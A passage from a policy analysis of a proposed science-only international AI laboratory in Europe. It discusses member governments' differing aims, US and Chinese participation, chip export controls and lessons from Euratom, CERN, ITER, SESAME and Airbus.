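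The early research plans also suggest that a science-only commitment would be hard to keep. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the priorities of the European Frontier AI initiative, apparently EFAI under an earlier name, included agentic AI and world models, which predict how a situation will develop. A world model trained on data from wind tunnels or fusion experiments could be science-only by design, but one trained on street videos could not, because it would also learn how pedestrians behave. Agents that work for people have to understand what those people want, so they too would need to learn about more than science. EFAI's founders also promise open science, and if that includes publishing model weights, they could not enforce a limit on how the models are used.

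The founders have not finished EFAI's statutes, so they could still reserve part of the laboratory for restricted systems, with its own budget and a rule that only a unanimous vote could change. Restricting the whole laboratory in this way would mean giving up much of what they say they want.

The EU's other schemes contain weaker limits. The civil-only rule probably applies to RAISE, which the European Commission funds through Horizon Europe, but it would still allow a chatbot for historians. At most, any advanced models that companies offer to researchers through RAISE would be science-only in how they are used. The gigafactories are moving away from even a civil-only limit. In the regulation that loosened Horizon Europe's rule, the EU describes them as future "key infrastructure" for AI in defence technologies.

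The strictest rule in force is still CERN's. Its planned physics model with Mistral has to serve the purposes in Article II of its Convention, and CERN would probably need written consent from all 25 members before it could set up a programme to model proteins. But Article II limits the purpose of CERN's research, not the subjects an AI system may cover, so CERN could build the physics model on top of one of Mistral's chatbots without breaking the Convention.

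## Could it serve governments with different aims?

A joint laboratory limited to science could serve governments that want research tools, trained people and other countries' data, but it could do little for those that want their own chatbots or better weapons. Many potential members want several of these things, so they would have to pursue some elsewhere.

### What governments say they want

Governments often mention independence from foreign suppliers in official statements. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). Von der Leyen said in June that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's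 digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists AI and semiconductors, along with energy and vaccines, among the things a sovereign country needs secure access to.

A science laboratory could offer only a narrow kind of independence. European biologists would not have to wait for Google DeepMind to build the next AlphaFold, but hospitals would still buy general-purpose AI from companies, and the laboratory would probably run on American chips.

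In September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without developing it, which may have made a science laboratory easier to justify. Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (2026) calls her position a major shift from 2025. It also quotes the policy researcher Nicole Lemke, who warns that Europe still needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying AI. A laboratory that trained its own scientific models, even small ones, would provide some of that depth.

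Governments also want work for their industries. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives on AI for health, transport, farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Canada and the EU want reciprocity in the industries where they cooperate, according to the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026). Manufacturers could use a science laboratory's models of materials or molecules. But a laboratory that spends €193 million a year has few large contracts to award, so a government that insisted on a fair return would be disappointed. The laboratory would also have to turn down some of the work industry wants most, such as software for dealing with customers.

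Countries without much compute mainly want access. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Laos, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement commits them to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and benefits all humanity (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

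A science laboratory could meet this aim well. Running a finished weather or protein model takes far less compute than training it, so a national weather service could run a weather model on a few good chips. Countries would also need local experts, whom free models do not provide, so the laboratory would have to pay for fellowships as well. A meteorologist from Laos, for example, could learn to adapt a model to the monsoon and then return home.

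Safety research is harder to fit in. The EU wants to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. Canada and Germany are interested in "safe-by-design" AI, including the work of Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). A science-only laboratory could study how to remove knowledge of people from training data, or how to check a model's output, but another institute would have to test whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

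Military advantage is the aim the laboratory must refuse outright. This would be awkward for governments that now treat defence as part of their AI policy, especially those of countries bordering Russia. Armies could still download the laboratory's published models, but it could decline to build models for them or give them early access.

### What the United States and China would gain or lose

The United States could get much of the benefit without joining. American physicists already work at CERN although their country is not a member, and anyone could use the models that a science laboratory published. Membership would add a vote, earlier access and perhaps data from foreign experiments.

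The United States also has its own programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It is meant to use government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers to train AI for science, and it serves national security as well. To join a civil laboratory, the United States would have to keep the security work separate from the science, at least in the joint work, and let other governments help choose the research.

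The United States would not have to give up its lead in frontier AI to take part, which matters because Trump regards AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He would therefore be unlikely to share a frontier model, but he might share a scientific one, such as a model of plasmas.

China would gain foreign data and collaborators, and a place in a project that Western governments trusted. It would have to let foreign inspectors see how the joint computers were used. China restricts exports of some data, including human genetic data, so it might contribute less to medicine than to fusion. It already has WAICO, an organisation with headquarters in Shanghai and no American member, and would have less influence in a laboratory that Europeans had designed.

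The United States and China would lose little by joining a science laboratory, but neither needs one. The other members would gain more from American chips and Chinese or American data than either power would gain from the other members. Founders should therefore plan a laboratory that works without either country.

### Euratom's rival reactors

Six European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. In *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, Guzzetti (1995) contrasts Euratom, whose aims were mainly economic and political, with CERN, which did pure research.

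France wanted its own nuclear weapons and had its own uranium, so it favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium. Its Euratom partners had no weapons programmes and bought American reactors, which used enriched uranium from the United States. Euratom could not impose a single reactor design or agree on a common research plan. According to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, a history from a Luxembourg research centre, France had joined partly to keep Germany from overtaking it.

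Disagreements among Euratom's members harmed its own laboratory, the Joint Research Centre. Each member wanted Euratom to spend money in its country in proportion to its contribution, so Euratom split the centre between Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. The centre received its funding in small amounts, and according to CVCE, its research was soon reduced to maintaining the equipment. After 1967, members could not agree on a new long-term programme and approved budgets one year at a time.

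The centre did have its own reactor project, ORGEL, which used heavy water and an organic coolant. The Commission closed it in June 1969 after ten years, when the next step would have been to build a large prototype and then power stations, according to Leny and Orlowski's *The ORGEL Project*. By then each large member had companies that wanted to sell other kinds of reactor. Oil had also become plentiful and cheap in the 1960s, which made nuclear power less urgent.

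Euratom's six member countries preferred to spend most of their public money for civil nuclear research on national programmes. Together they spent almost as much on this research as the United States did, according to Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), so money was not the main obstacle. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a paper on the French and Italian nuclear industries, adds that the members' industries were too unequal for a common reactor to suit them all.

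Member governments could disagree over a joint laboratory that built general-purpose AI. France has an AI company, Mistral, and would have reason to oppose a public laboratory that gave away a competing model. Countries without such a company might want the free model. A model of fusion plasmas would cause less disagreement because no member has a large business selling one.

### Why Russia lost its place at CERN but not at ITER

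Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and around 500 scientists from Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments under cooperation agreements. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. The Council later decided not to renew the agreements, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

CERN did not cut all ties with Russia. It kept its agreement with JINR, an institute near Moscow that Russia mostly funds, because JINR is an intergovernmental organisation. Ukraine objected to keeping the agreement. Russian physicists employed by institutes in other countries could also stay at CERN.

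ITER kept Russia as a full member after the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022, nine months into the war, a ship left St Petersburg for France with a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across that Russia had built for the reactor. Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea were imposing sanctions on Russia at the time, but they still needed the magnet. ITER's founding agreement also has no procedure for expelling a member.

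CERN broke with Russia over the war in Ukraine, while ITER did not. Closeness to commercial use cannot explain the difference, because particle physics is further from commercial use than fusion. CERN could replace Russia's money and equipment at a tolerable cost and only had to let agreements expire. ITER's other members would have had to rewrite a treaty and rebuild unique parts.

An AI laboratory would probably be closer to CERN in how well it could withstand a member leaving, because chips and cash are fairly easy to replace. The other members might need a country's data only until the model had been trained on it, unless that country kept supplying new measurements, for example from a working fusion experiment. But this also gives the others less reason to tolerate a member they have fallen out with.

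### SESAME

SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, produces intense X-rays that scientists use to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. It opened in 2017 under rules modelled on CERN's. According to CERN, Israel and the Palestinian Authority were founder members. Iran, Pakistan, Egypt, Turkey, Cyprus and Jordan also belong to it.

SESAME's members have shared a synchrotron through conflicts that ended most other contact between them. Two Iranian physicists who had been involved in SESAME were assassinated in Tehran in 2010, and Iran blamed Israel. Both countries were still members when they fought a twelve-day war in June 2025.

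A synchrotron like SESAME gives nobody a weapon or a large market, so governments can ignore it when relations are bad. For the same reason, they have little incentive to pay for it. SESAME reused parts of a retired German machine, and the EU helped pay for new magnets. Sanctions on Iran's banks kept the country from paying its contributions for years. SESAME is good evidence that hostile governments can share a modest laboratory, but little evidence of whether they would share an expensive one.

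### Does cooperation depend on distance from the market?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that governments keep cooperating while the results are far from commercial or military use, and stop when the results get close to it. Antonio Ruberti, a former European research commissioner, wrote in his preface to Guzzetti's book that the "relative distance from the market" had influenced how European research programmes developed.

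The best evidence comes from Euratom, whose members could not agree on a power reactor but later built the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment in England, with Britain and other countries that had since joined. They argued for about two years over where to put it, but it ran from 1983 to 2023. Fusion was decades from the market, so no member had a fusion industry to protect.

The International Space Station shows that rival governments can cooperate on technology with military uses. The United States and Russia have run it together since 1998, including during the war in Ukraine, even though rockets are closely related to missiles. They never had to share their rocket designs, and each runs parts of the station that the other needs. Russian equipment helps keep it in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of the electricity. One of the US government's original aims was to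 keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work. Military concerns still limited the membership, through a US law that has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011.

Airbus is a more serious problem for the hypothesis because it was commercial from the start. French and German companies founded it in 1970 with their governments' support, and Spanish and British companies joined later. The companies made different parts of the same aircraft and sold the finished planes together. No European country could have matched Boeing on its own, and the partners could see fairly soon whether customers wanted the product.

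Urenco's work has even more direct commercial and military uses. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Two of those countries belonged to Euratom, which was failing at the time. Urenco is still in business more than 50 years later, but sharing the technology contributed to nuclear proliferation. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

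Whether research is far from commercial use is therefore only part of why members stay in a joint project. They seem to stay when they cannot do as well alone, whether or not the results are useful. Research far from commercial use helps because it leaves them less to gain from working alone. France left less to Euratom because it believed it could build its own reactors, whereas none of the Airbus partners had a realistic chance against Boeing alone. Even when the research is far from commercial use, the others may remove a partner they can manage without, as Russia's removal from CERN shows.

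This conclusion rests on a few famous projects that differ in many other ways. But unlike the simple version, it fits both the Joint European Torus and Airbus.

The forecast for a science laboratory is mixed under the revised version. Few countries could assemble the best data on fusion or rare diseases by themselves, so they would have a reason to stay. But a field can move closer to commercial use while the laboratory is working on it. Google's parent company founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, three years after the first version of AlphaFold, and by early 2024 Isomorphic had agreements with two drug companies worth up to almost $3 billion. A member with a large drug industry might then prefer to keep its data at home. The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing on who owns the results before anyone knows what they are worth.

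### Three possible memberships

The laboratory could admit any country, start with Europe, Canada and other middle powers, or be part of an alliance led by the United States. Middle powers have considerable resources but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

| | Worldwide | Europe, Canada and other middle powers | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Many possible contributors, but most could pay little | Enough for a science laboratory, not for a frontier one | The most, if Congress keeps paying |
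| Chips | Washington might refuse to supply them if China or Russia belonged | Available now, subject to American rules | The most secure supply |
| Speed of agreement | Slow, unless members promise little | About a year with an EU legal form, longer by treaty | Quick if Washington decides alone, slower if allies want a vote |
| Legitimacy | The broadest | Good among members, weaker in poorer countries | Weak outside the alliance |

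Export controls are the biggest obstacle to worldwide membership. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has repeatedly changed which chips it allows. It also restricts sales to Russia. The controls can still apply after the chips reach another country, so putting the computer in Geneva would not remove the obstacle. Members that could not import the chips might use them remotely, but the United States could object to that too.

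Europeans can't take their chip supply for granted either. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that exempted 18 close allies from limits on how many advanced chips they could import. Poland and Luxembourg, both now founders of EFAI, were not exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A joint laboratory in Europe could order its chips early and put its computer in a country with good access, but it could not prevent the US government from issuing another rule.

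A science laboratory is less exposed to this than a frontier one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on chips that Google had introduced in 2018, so a worldwide laboratory could do useful work with older chips or Chinese ones. Training would be slower, and a laboratory that used both kinds would have to adapt its software twice.

Agreements among many countries also take longer to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Negotiators also have to choose between many members and strict rules. The Paris climate agreement, for example, imposed few legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

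Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement about a year after China proposed it, which looks like an exception, but its published aims are broad and it has no laboratory to pay for. Cihon and colleagues were also writing about rules for AI, which work badly if important countries stay out. A laboratory can start with five members and admit others later, as long as the first five can pay for it.

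Middle powers could afford that start. The Logic reports that Canada's government has committed C$705 million to a new supercomputing system, which is more than the price of LUMI-AI. But Europe and Canada together still do not match the huge data centres in the United States, Loupia (2026) reports in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but argues that such countries can preserve meaningful choice if they act together. That seems realistic in scientific AI, where the best data matter more than the largest computer.

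Governments have laid some groundwork. Canada has joined EuroHPC and plans to negotiate entry to the next Horizon Europe. Norway and Finland have agreed to explore joining the technology alliance that Canada and Germany started in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) and *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). These are mostly agreements to hold talks, and they mainly concern sovereignty rather than science.

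A US-led alliance would have the most money and the best chips, but it would give allies a new reason to worry about dependence on the United States. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra criticises a related plan, in which Europe would supply industrial data and expertise while relying on American frontier models. She argues that it would let American companies capture more of Europe's economy. A science laboratory could limit this dependence by giving every member a right to copies of the data and the finished models, so that the others could carry on if the United States left. They would need that right in writing, because Congress could cut the laboratory's funding as it did ITER's.

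Legitimacy is the best argument for worldwide membership. At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". That matters more for rules that affect everyone than for a model of proteins, but a laboratory run by rich countries might neglect tropical diseases or African weather. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that middle powers could be neutral inspectors of AI agreements. Washington and Beijing might both accept them in that role, though a science laboratory would not need it.

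Europe, Canada and a few other middle powers are therefore the most practical founders of a science-only laboratory. They can pay for it and, for now, buy the chips, and they could begin before the United States or China had decided whether to take part. They could give poorer countries free use of the models and seats on the committee that chooses research, without asking them to share the cost. The United States and China could contribute to particular projects, as non-members do at CERN. A fusion model might be the easiest joint project to start with, since both countries already belong to ITER.
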